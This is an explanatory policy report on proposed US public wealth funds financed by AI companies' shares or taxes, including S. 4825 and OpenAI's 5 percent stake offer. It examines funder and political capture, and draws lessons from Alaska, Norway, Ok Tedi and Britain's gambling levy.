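# Keeping AI-funded public wealth funds from capture by their funders

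## What a public wealth fund paid for by AI companies is, and what capture by its funders means

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and runs for public purposes. Most start when a government earns more from oil, gas or another commodity than it wants to spend at once. It invests the surplus in shares, bonds and property, and spends the returns later. Texas set up the earliest fund in the mid-19th century to pay for schools out of land sales, and Kuwait and Kiribati followed in the 1950s with oil and phosphate money (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

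A public wealth fund is a sovereign wealth fund meant to give every citizen a share of the returns. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used the name in April 2026 for a fund it proposed for the United States. This and similar proposals are distinctive because AI companies would pay for the fund, in shares or cash. A public body would hold and invest these contributions, and citizens would receive the proceeds. These companies are the fund's funders, and they have a lot to gain or lose from what governments and voters think of them. Anyone designing such a fund has to find a way for the companies to pay for it without also steering it.

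Alaska's Permanent Fund is the closest existing model. The state owns it and has put surplus oil revenue into it since 1976. It holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Since 1982, residents aged one or older have received a yearly dividend from it, which peaked above $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. The fund also helps pay for the state budget, so dividends and public services draw on the same money.

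Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is more than twenty times larger. The Norwegian state set it up in 1990 to invest petroleum revenue and still owns it. Zuckerman values it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen. It doesn't pay citizens directly, but the government spends part of the return through the national budget. To make the country's wealth less dependent on oil, the fund invests in thousands of companies around the world and owns more than 2 percent of all European shares.

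### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a federal sovereign wealth fund, which might be used to buy TikTok. Economists on the left and right objected that a government running a deficit has no surplus to invest and would have to borrow. Fortune found little progress on the fund by July 2026. The administration instead took stakes in individual companies, including Intel and US Steel.

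In October 2025, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, published several policy ideas it thought worth further study in *Preparing for AI's economic impact*. The paper grouped them by how severe the economic disruption might be. They included national funds with stakes in AI, but Anthropic did not offer its own shares.

OpenAI proposed its version, the Public Wealth Fund, six months later in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as one of a set of ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no money in financial markets. It could invest in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together who would pay for the fund. Gardels, in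 *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, fills that gap with an older suggestion by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares. A company that paid this tax for ten years would give up roughly a fifth of its equity.

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the public could be made partners of the AI companies, which he said "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Stocktwits' *Trump’s Government Wants A Piece Of Big AI?* relayed a press report that the administration was considering a plan for AI firms to give up some shares voluntarily. Anthropic published a second policy paper that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which it reserved "sovereign wealth models" for unprecedented unemployment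 and said it was less certain about the right answers in that case. The company more firmly backed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). People would own these investment accounts individually, with priority for workers whose jobs AI threatens.

On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Every company with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to leave the government owning half of the company. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them. The payout rule, meaning the formula for how much leaves the fund each year and who gets it, would make 5 percent of the fund's average market value available annually. In support, the bill's findings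 quote OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's remark that such a fund could "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably".

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, gave two figures that most press coverage repeated, a fund worth $7 trillion and a payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which does come to a little over $1,000 each for some 340 million people, but the bill does not entitle anyone to that payment. It authorizes Congress to appropriate the money and leaves Congress to divide it between direct payments and health care, education, housing and the environment. The press release also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI valuations fall. That is true only in the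 sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares. The fund would own half of each company, so it would take half of every loss.

Two weeks after Sanders introduced his bill, the *FT* (2026) reported that OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, on the understanding that other American AI companies would give similar stakes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range as 1 to 5 percent and says the talks with the White House had gone on for more than a year. According to The Next Web (2026), the company would donate the shares, so the government would not have to pay for them. Axios described the talks as very preliminary and noted that the government had taken its 9.9 percent stake in Intel under an existing law, the CHIPS Act, while a deal with the AI companies would probably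 need a new law.

The gap between the two plans is easier to see in dollars per person. Five percent of OpenAI at that valuation is about $43 billion, which would pay each American roughly six dollars a year under the payout rule in S. 4825. Similar gifts from the other large AI companies would multiply that payment several times over, but it would still be a small fraction of the Alaska dividend.

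Axios also mentioned Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, as another place for donated shares. According to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026), any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have an account, the government puts $1,000 into the accounts of citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and the money goes into funds that track broad US share indexes. By October, when Brown's *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's case for the program, the Treasury had automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million children. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Bessent said in a television interview that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift to the program, but he did not name the donor or the amount.

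Talk of putting AI shares into Trump Accounts goes further than anything officials have put in place. Bessent's November remarks, also reported in Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026), concerned one person's gift, not a transfer by a company. The accounts hold index funds, so unless the rules changed, somebody would have to sell a block of OpenAI or Anthropic stock and put in the cash. Trump Accounts also differ in kind from a public wealth fund, since each child owns a separate account and most adults would get nothing.

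No other AI company has publicly agreed to match OpenAI's offer. Tom's Hardware reported in July that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. It is less clear whether Anthropic refused. LeoDex's *White House Explores Equity Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic* states that it declined, but a June report relayed by Stocktwits said the company was not yet part of the discussion. The better-supported reading is that Anthropic stayed out, for reasons it has not explained publicly.

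As of early December 2026, the United States has no AI-funded public wealth fund and no enacted law that would create one. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill since the day Sanders introduced it, when it was referred to the Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a late-August briefing for members of Congress, found that the White House had released no details of its own plan as of July. Part of the public will get a share of the AI boom sooner through pension plans. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expected large public plans to profit from Anthropic's stock-market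 listing long before any of these proposals came to fruition.

### Funder capture and dependence

Funder capture is a funder's power to steer the fund's payouts, investments or public image toward its own interest, whether or not it uses that power. If a company may stop contributing whenever it likes, the fund's managers have to consider how the company might react before each decision, even if it never complains. Under this definition, people drafting a law can look for such powers in its text before anyone has had the chance to abuse them.

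Payouts are the most direct channel. A donor chooses how much to give, when, and usually to whom. Even a founder who makes an unobjectionable gift, such as money for children's savings accounts, has decided in place of a legislature that children should come before laid-off workers. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to philanthropy, but EconoTimes reports from a securities filing that they can revoke the pledges. A public program that planned its budget around such pledges would have a strong reason to keep the donors content.

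Funders can also capture a fund less visibly, through its investments. The fund can serve them by buying their shares when they need capital, by refusing to sell when a sale would hurt the price, or by rescuing them. Sanders anticipated rescues, and the U.S. Senate text forbids using the fund's money to prevent the failure of any AI company. OpenAI's outline would spread the money over AI companies and firms "adopting and deploying AI", which include OpenAI's customers. That is weak evidence of self-interest, because almost any broad portfolio would hold the same firms. It would matter much more if a funder had a say in which of them the fund bought.

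Funders can also capture the public narrative. A fund that sends money to every household is excellent advertising for whoever gets the credit. Investors who spoke to Axios thought the 5 percent offer looked like a publicity stunt, and Tech Policy Press described OpenAI's April paper as "marketing copy dressed as policy proposals", though the clearest example of that criticism concerns the paper's advice to would-be entrepreneurs, not the fund. OpenAI's research funding is a more concrete worry. The company set up a program of fellowships and grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work that builds on its policy ideas. By June it had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients. OpenAI invited people to challenge the ideas as well as refine them, and the sums are small for a firm of its size. Still, it may end up funding a good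 part of the expert discussion of an OpenAI-funded public fund.

Dependence is a fourth route to the same result. A state or a public may be reluctant to move against a company whose success pays them, even if the company does nothing to encourage this. In July 2026 the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios pointed out that a government with 5 percent of the company would have a vested interest in that decision, and Tom's Hardware placed the offer days after Washington had delayed one of those models, GPT-5.6. According to the *FT*, OpenAI wanted to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in" from the administration. Zuckerman suspects that a fund may mainly protect the companies from regulation and competition, and the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives perverse. These are all predictions,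 based on the timing of the offer and the logic of ownership, since no AI stake yet exists to study.

A larger fund would create more dependence on AI companies. A voter would hardly notice six dollars a year, though a $43 billion holding might matter to the officials in charge of it. At $1,000 a person, about what Alaskans have been getting lately, voters would have a reason to worry about AI companies' share prices. So Sanders's plan, the toughest on the companies, would also create the most dependence. Its supporters can answer that the government would hold half the votes and would not need to be timid. But it could act boldly only if whoever casts the votes is willing to let the fund's value fall.

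### Capture by politicians

Politicians, as well as companies, might try to steer a fund worth several trillion dollars. They could raise payouts before an election, punish a company that has annoyed the president, or protect jobs in a chairman's home state. Most criticism of S. 4825 concerns this kind of political influence. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that federal representatives with a common list of goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. US antitrust law normally forbids one person to serve as a director of two competitors, because the companies might stop competing. The bill bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same instructions. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which also favors free markets, makes a similar complaint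 about OpenAI's paper, arguing that such schemes really amount to "the entanglement of business and government".

Part of this dispute is about whether public control of AI companies is a good thing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants it, and his office's announcement quotes him saying that the American people need the ability to slow the technology down. Political capture starts when officials use the fund for their own ends, such as reelection or revenge. Using the fund's votes for the purposes written in the law is not capture, however much the companies dislike it. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell the two apart, because a vote against a chief executive whom the president dislikes may look just like a vote for public safety.

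Protecting a fund from companies tends to expose it to politicians, and vice versa. If a law keeps the companies away by letting the president choose the people who run the fund, those people owe their jobs to the president. If a private trust holds the money to keep it out of politics, somebody has to write the trust's terms, and companies that provide the shares will expect to write them. Voting rights raise the same difficulty. A fund that never votes its shares cannot harass a company, but it cannot restrain one either, so the existing managers keep control while the public carries half the risk. A guaranteed check to every citizen looks like the safest way to stop a legislature from taking the money, but the more people count on the check, the harder it becomes for any government to regulate the companies behind it.

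It also helps to keep dependence separate from both kinds of capture, because rules about appointments, conflicts of interest and voting can limit what companies and politicians do to a fund but do very little about the public's attachment to its dividend.

### The comparison with oil

Supporters of these funds point to Alaska and Norway, and S. 4825 opens with the principle behind the comparison: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The main objection is that AI is not a public resource the way oil is. Norway's offshore oil belongs to the Norwegian state and most of Alaska's came from state land, so a company that pumps it pays for something it did not own. The value of OpenAI or Anthropic comes from their staff's work and their investors' money. A law that takes half the shares takes them from their existing owners, and the Congressional Research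 Service expects that the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

Oil also stays where it is, while AI companies can move. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted that S. 4825 would push them abroad. Sanders's staff anticipated that. The bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says a company that moved offshore would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. Such rules can catch a company that leaves, but they are much less useful against researchers and investors who decide to build the next company somewhere else.

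Most importantly for a fund, an AI company can fail, whereas oil is still in the ground after its price crashes. The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that US share valuations were historically high, and compared the AI boom to the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dot-com bubble, all of which ended in painful corrections. Zuckerman adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to turn a profit. Norway protects itself by investing its oil money in shares of thousands of unrelated companies. A fund that held only AI shares would instead tie the public's income to a single industry, one that might also be taking people's jobs.

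The usual reply is that AI models were built from other people's work. Their developers trained them on books, songs, journalism, computer code and online conversations that millions of people produced over generations, mostly without asking or paying anyone. S. 4825 calls AI a public resource for this reason, and Sanders's staff quote Altman as saying that the models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity". On this view, AI companies, like oil companies, put skill and capital into extracting something valuable that belonged to everyone.

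This argument has some merit, because it explains why the public might have a claim on AI companies that it does not have on, say, a successful restaurant chain. But it proves less than its supporters need. Unlike oil, written knowledge is not used up when a model trains on it. Much of that knowledge belongs to particular authors, who would have a better claim to payment than the average citizen, and S. 4825 would give them nothing extra. Much of it also came from outside the United States, while the money would go to Americans. Finally, the argument does not establish whether the right share is 5 percent or 50.

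However, a government does not need to own something to tax it. It taxes restaurant chains, for example, without first establishing who invented cooking. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance advisor quoted by Axios, responded to the 5 percent offer with "JUST. TAX. THEM." If that is right, the case for making AI companies pay does not need the comparison to oil. The comparison is still useful once the money is in the fund, because Alaska and Norway have decades of experience investing public wealth and keeping legislatures from spending it too fast. But neither had to collect the money from companies that could leave, sue, or offer a smaller gift instead.

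## How the companies pay in: tax, negotiated transfer or gift

An AI company might put shares into a public fund because a law requires it, because it made a deal with the government, or as a gift. Washington was discussing all of these in 2026. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasted Sanders's compulsory tax with the voluntary stakes Trump had in mind, and Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) listed a further option, federal funding in exchange for equity. A 5 percent stake is worth the same to the fund by any of these routes, but the route affects how much the company can ask for in return and how easily it can stop contributing.

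| | Tax | Negotiated transfer | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount | The legislature, by formula | The company and officials, by contract | The company |
| Who can stop it | The legislature, or a court that strikes down the law | Either side before signing; after that, it depends on the contract | The company, until it hands over the shares |
| What the payer gets | Nothing specific to it | Whatever it bargained for | Goodwill, and often a say in how the fund uses the money |
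| Examples | S. 4825; Britain's gambling levy | The US government's stake in Intel | OpenAI's 5 percent offer; donations to GambleAware |

In practice the categories overlap. A company can call a payment a gift even though it received something valuable in return, as happened with a copper mine in Papua New Guinea.

### BHP's gift of the Ok Tedi mine

In February 2002 the Australian mining company BHP gave its 52 percent stake in Ok Tedi, a very profitable gold and copper mine in Papua New Guinea's Western Province, to a new fund that would spend the mine's dividends on the country's development. The fullest account of the deal is in *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2019), the Singapore High Court's judgment in a later lawsuit over who controlled the fund.

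The mine had badly damaged the local environment. The planned dam for mining waste had proved unworkable, and the state had approved other arrangements. In late 2000 BHP said it wanted to close the mine early because it worried that the damage might hurt its finances and reputation. Prime Minister Sir Mekere Morauta wanted to keep the mine open because it earned a significant part of the national income. After about a year of negotiation, they agreed that BHP would leave, the mine would keep running, and a company set up in Singapore, PNG Sustainable Development Program, would take over BHP's shares.

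In return for BHP's gift, the state released the company from liability for the damage, agreed to cover claims against it, promised not to prosecute it, and committed to writing these promises into law. The fund also indemnified BHP, so money meant for development could be used to cover the company's legal liabilities.

Papua New Guinea's government presented the Ok Tedi bill in mid-December 2001 and the National Parliament passed it later the same day, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Big Ugly at Ok Tedi* (2002). The *Mining (Ok Tedi Mine Continuation (Ninth Supplemental) Agreement) Act 2001* (2001) forbade state bodies to "take, pursue or in any way support" environmental proceedings against BHP, and defined proceedings broadly enough to include inquiries and investigations. Affected villages signed separate compensation agreements with the mining company. Under the act, the signature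 of anyone who claimed to represent a village bound everyone in it, including children not yet born.

BHP also kept the right to appoint three of the fund's six directors, while three state agencies appointed one each. BHP and the state could each veto changes to the Program Rules, the part of the fund's constitution that governed its spending. BHP's chief executive at the time later testified that the company wanted limits on how the fund would operate. That was reasonable for a donor who feared that a government might divert the money. The fund's governance caused no disputes for its first ten years.

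In October 2012, the fund's directors changed its constitution so that the directors BHP had appointed would choose their own successors. Morauta, who had negotiated the deal as prime minister, became chairman. Meanwhile, a new prime minister, Peter O'Neill, had ordered an investigation into whether the fund's money was benefiting the people, and his government began talks on buying the fund's mine shares. The talks failed. On September 19, 2013, Parliament canceled those shares, which by then amounted to 63.4 percent of the mine (Bice 2013, *Ok Tedi immunity gone, with implications beyond BHP*). It issued the same number of new shares to the state and left the prime minister to decide whether to pay any compensation. In a separate bill, Parliament repealed BHP's legal immunity, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PNG government takes control of Ok Tedi mine*.

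The fund responded by abolishing the state agencies' right to appoint directors. The state then tried to install its own managers, and the dispute went to court in Singapore, where the fund was incorporated. By then the fund held more than $1.33 billion. The state argued that a partly oral agreement from 2001 gave it permanent rights of oversight, which the fund could not remove without the state's consent. The High Court found no such agreement, and the state lost its appeal in *Independent State of Papua New Guinea v PNG Sustainable Development Program Ltd* (2020). A neutral adviser to the 2001 talks had testified that the parties knew they could lock in the appointment of directors but chose to lock in only the Program Rules. The judges concluded that the directors could not change the fund's purpose, but that the state had no right to pick the directors.

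The episode went badly for both sides, for reasons that would apply to an AI fund. BHP's immunity rested on a statute, so a later parliament could remove it. The state's seats on the board rested on articles that the fund's own members could change. The only terms that survived were those that neither side could change alone. More important, BHP received immunity in return for its gift. AI companies also face lawsuits and possible prosecutions for harm, and a release from them could easily be worth more than 5 percent of a company's shares. Press accounts of OpenAI's offer mention no request for immunity, but a government that negotiates privately for shares will have many other favors to offer.

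### How Britain replaced donations with a levy

Britain used to fund gambling addiction treatment with donations from the gambling industry. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, required each license holder to donate to an approved organization every year but had no power to set the amount. Most of the money went to a charity called GambleAware. The UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* (2023) records that donations rose from around £10 million in 2019 to around £50 million in 2023, largely because five big operators had promised, after meetings with a minister, to raise their contributions from 0.1 percent to 1 percent of what they won from customers. The Commission published total donations each year but not what each operator gave.

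By then the main complaint was about the source of the money, not the amount. In February 2022 Claire Murdoch, NHS England's national mental health director, told the charity GambleAware that NHS England would stop taking its money for specialist gambling clinics (*Letter to GambleAware from Claire Murdoch*, 2022). Patients had expressed concern about using services that the industry paid for, and clinicians saw a conflict of interest. BBC News' *NHS stops taking gambling funds to treat addiction* put the clinics' share at only £1.2 million of the £16 million that GambleAware had received from the industry over nine months. Some researchers had also refused industry money for fear that it would compromise them or expose them to lobbying, according to a minister's statement in October 2023 (UK Parliament, *Publication of a consultation on the statutory levy on gambling operators*, 2023).

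The British gambling industry offered to pay more. Its trade association, whose members make up 90 percent of the market, proposed that online companies give 1 percent and casinos 0.4 percent, the same rates the government was proposing for them. Ministers chose a compulsory levy anyway, because more money would not make the system independent. They relied more on evidence of distrust than on proof of interference: the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) refers to a "perception" that the industry influenced where the money went. But the distrust did damage, because clinics and researchers that turn the money down can't do the work it was meant to pay for. An AI dividend is less likely to have this problem, since few people will refuse a check because of who funded it. But the researchers and auditors who judge the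 fund are in much the same position as the British clinics and researchers.

Since April 6, 2025, licensed gambling operators in Britain have paid a levy set as a fixed percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly stakes minus winnings. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists rates of 1.1 percent for online operators, 0.5 percent for casinos and betting shops, 0.2 percent for bingo halls, adult arcades and racecourse bookmakers, and 0.1 percent for several smaller categories. The first year raised just under £120 million, against a forecast of £90 million to £100 million. Half of the money goes to treatment, which NHS England commissions in England, 30 percent to prevention, under a government public health office, and 20 percent to research, most of it through the national research funding agency. Scottish and Welsh authorities commission treatment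 and prevention in their own countries. Ministers and the Treasury approve the spending, and the government has promised a review by 2030. The levy didn't require a new act, because the Gambling Act 2005 already contained a power to impose one, which no government had used.

The change also had drawbacks. GambleAware, which had long argued for a statutory system, decided to close by the end of March 2026. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, which Beyond the Vote (2026) republished, the charity warned that the support system would be fragmented from April 1, partly because some of the new public bodies had asked for its help too late. An AI fund that starts with a tax would avoid this kind of transition, but companies that can't withhold their payments can still lobby for a lower rate, as oil companies have done for decades in Alaska.

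### The tax clause of S. 4825

The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill counts sales from a broad range of AI businesses toward its $200 million threshold: models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, the data centers that run them, the chips and other hardware inside, and advanced robotics. This definition would cover a chipmaker such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* predicts that the tax will reach well beyond the industry's leaders.

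To give the government half ownership, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would cut a 10 percent investor's stake to 5 percent. The company would pay no cash. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. The requirement would override any provision in the company's charter that limited the number of shares or required a shareholder vote to issue more.

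The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have the same 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the tax would then fall only on the new AI company. Missing the deadline would not postpone the tax. Ninety days is very short, since a large corporate breakup often takes a year or more.

Several rules make the tax hard to avoid:

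- A company that later issues shares, including shares for its employees, has to issue the same number again to the fund. The tax is therefore "one-time" only for a company that never issues another share.
- Buying back shares before the tax falls due does not reduce the amount owed.
- Related companies count as one for the $200 million threshold, so splitting into smaller units does not help.
- Large business customers have to report what they spend on AI and with whom, which gives the tax authorities a way to check the companies' figures.
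- The shareholder test for companies that move offshore is stricter than existing law, which generally requires the old shareholders to own at least 80 percent of the new parent, not just over half. The test based on where the managers work applies only if at least a quarter of the group's staff, payroll, assets or income is in the United States too. A company with substantial business in its new home country is exempt.

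A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent of its shares instead of 50. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes a $1 million penalty for failing to pay, but the bill applies that penalty to failing to file a return. A million dollars is too small to deter a company of this size, so the 60 percent rule is the real deterrent.

The Congressional Research Service foresees a constitutional challenge to the bill but does not name the grounds. One likely ground is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Shareholders would argue that the bill does this by taking half their company for nothing. The government would answer that every tax takes property without compensation.

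The other likely objection is more technical and may be more dangerous. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, such as a property tax, among the states in proportion to their population, with an exception for income taxes. Nobody could design a workable tax on AI companies that way. S. 4825 therefore calls its levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which is exempt from the population rule. Courts may not accept that label because, once a company passes the $200 million threshold, the amount it owes depends on how many shares it has, not on how much AI business it does.

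Supporters have a precedent for collecting a tax in something other than money. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. The decision helps answer the objection that a tax must be payable in cash. It does not address the population rule, which binds Congress but not the states, or whether a tax can give the collector seats on a company's board.

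Taxes have practical advantages over newer kinds of regulation. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that governments already know how to assess, collect and audit taxes. Congress can also pass tax laws with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Reconciliation is only for measures that mainly affect revenue and spending, though, so to pass S. 4825 this way, Congress would probably have to remove its forced breakups and perhaps its rules on company boards.

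A cash tax would avoid many of these difficulties. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise on data centers' energy use, which is much easier to defend as a tax on an activity. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues for ordinary taxation of this kind instead, because it separates sharing AI's profits from controlling the technology. A fund could still buy shares of its choice with the cash. But it would have to pay market price, so people who want the public to gain from a large rise in AI share prices would lose the main attraction of Sanders's plan.

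### Whether the government can accept donated shares

OpenAI's offer raises the separate legal question of whether officials may accept it. A US agency may accept a gift only if a statute allows it. Without this rule, donors could pay for programs that Congress had declined to fund.

Two existing statutes come close to covering shares. One lets the Treasury accept gifts of stock and similar property, but only if it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the public debt. The other lets the Commerce Department accept gifts of property that help it do its own work. Neither would let an agency hold a block of OpenAI shares for decades and pay the income to citizens, and the Constitution requires Congress to appropriate any money before it leaves the Treasury. An agency might therefore be able to accept the shares for these limited purposes, but a fund that pays dividends to the public needs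 an act of Congress. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said of Trump's 2025 order that a federal fund "cannot be created by executive order".

The government's stake in Intel is a poor precedent for a stake in OpenAI. The administration got its Intel shares by converting CHIPS Act grants at $20.47 a share. It did not need a new appropriation because that money was already available, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* explains. OpenAI has no such grant to convert. The Intel deal is also legally doubtful. Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) argued that it did not appear to be legal. Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026) found no clear legal basis for the administration's stakes in general, and discussed a Republican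 House bill that would supply one.

Legal doubts might not stop a deal that both sides want, because neither the company nor the administration would sue, and American courts rarely let ordinary taxpayers challenge how the government handles its property. The doubts would matter later, when a new administration could sell the shares or the company could claim that the transfer was never valid and ask for them back. Congress can resolve the doubts by authorizing the gift, and it can set the terms for company gifts in the same act.

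### Terms that take away a company's leverage

A tax law already includes most of the necessary terms, because the formula is public, payment is compulsory and there is no contract to negotiate. With a gift or a negotiated transfer, someone has to write those terms into the agreement.

The first is an irrevocable transfer, which the giver cannot take back, suspend or attach new conditions to. Shares suit this well because a company can hand them all over in one day. A promise to give 1 percent a year for five years is much weaker, because each installment gives the company a new chance to bargain. If a company insists on installments, the law should make the whole amount a debt that a court can enforce. It should also rule out conditions that would return the shares if the government passed a particular regulation, since these would give the government a financial reason not to pass it. But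 an irrevocable transfer binds only the giver. Parliament took the shares BHP had given the fund, even though BHP never asked for them back.

One formula should apply to every firm. Altman proposed that all the leading American AI developers give the same percentage, which is a good start, but gifts of the same percentage can still be unequal. One company might hand over ordinary shares and another a class with no votes, or shares in a subsidiary that owns little of value. S. 4825 solves the share-class problem by taking half of every class. Britain charges different rates to casinos and bingo halls, but it sets them in published regulations, so no single company can bargain for its own rate. Alaska went further and wrote its fund's share of oil royalties into the state constitution.

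The hardest thing to prevent is a side agreement on regulation. AMD and Nvidia have already agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A law on AI gifts could state that a contribution has no effect on the company's licenses, investigations, government contracts or legal liability, and that any promise to the contrary is void. It could also keep the officials who decide on model releases out of the negotiations. Such a law couldn't stop a company from hoping that its gift will buy goodwill, but it would help an official who wanted to rule against a donor.

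Finally, the government should publish every contract in full before it takes effect. Papua New Guinea's lawsuit depended on whether the parties had an unwritten agreement, which is hard to argue when a published contract states that it is the entire agreement. Britain's figures did not show how much each operator had given, so the public could not tell which companies were paying their share. The government also has to publish early enough for people to object. Papua New Guinea's Parliament voted on BHP's immunity on the day it received the bill.

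### What the contributions would be worth

The yearly payment of about six dollars a person from OpenAI's offer is based on the company's $852 billion valuation in its March 2026 funding round. The stake would be worth about $125 per US resident, but the fund would keep the shares and pay out only a fraction of their value. Both figures would rise in proportion to the size of the stake and the valuation.

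| Contribution | Value of the stake | Per resident | Yearly payout at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI at $3 trillion | $150 billion | $440 | $22 |
| 50 percent of OpenAI at $852 billion | $426 billion | $1,250 | $63 |
| 5 percent of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,060 | $103 |
| 50 percent of all companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |

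The $852 billion figure is nine months old and may be out of date. Axios suggested in June that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be worth trillions, and used a $3 trillion company as its example. Even at that valuation, OpenAI's gift would pay each person less than $2 a month. The larger sums come from including more companies or taking a bigger share of each.

Sanders's $7 trillion estimate for a half share implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion, about 16 times OpenAI's March valuation. That total almost certainly includes chipmakers and the AI operations of the biggest technology companies, and nobody knows what those operations would be worth after a forced separation. The estimate also assumes that share prices would hold steady while the government took half of every company and half the votes, though some investors would surely sell.

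Private valuations can also overstate what a stake would sell for. OpenAI's is based on the price a limited group of investors paid for newly issued shares, which often carry protections that ordinary shares lack. The fund might get considerably less if it tried to sell 5 percent of the company. S. 4825 would value shares that have a market price at that price, and would have the Treasury value the rest from recent transactions, appraisals or another reasonable method. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so they now have a market price. For a company that remains private, the Treasury would often have to rely on the price from its last funding round, which the company helped to negotiate.

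## The legal body that holds the money

There are four main options for who owns the shares a company hands over. A company with no say under the fund's present rules may still hope to get those rules changed, so the first thing to check about any owner is who can rewrite its rules and how hard that is.

| Form | Who can change the rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional fund | A supermajority of the legislature, usually with a public vote | The principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund |
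| Account under an ordinary statute | A simple majority of the legislature | Alaska's earnings reserve; Norway's fund |
| Public corporation | The legislature for its founding statute, its own board for internal policies | The corporation that invests Alaska's fund |
| Private trust or charity | Whoever the founding document names, sometimes with a court or a state official | Meta's Oversight Board Trust; the OpenAI Foundation; the Ok Tedi fund |

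Funds often mix these forms. In Alaska, the constitution protects the original deposits, an ordinary statute governs the earnings, and a public corporation invests both.

### Alaska's protected principal and spendable earnings

Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to set revenue aside for a particular purpose, because its framers thought this took control of spending away from elected officials. The state therefore needed an amendment before it could start a fund, and voters approved one in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518 (Johnston, *Revisiting The Permanent Fund Compact*, 2026). The amendment requires at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties and related income to go into the fund. The state may invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. A statute later raised the share to 50 percent for leases issued after 1979, according to the Alaska Permanent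 Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

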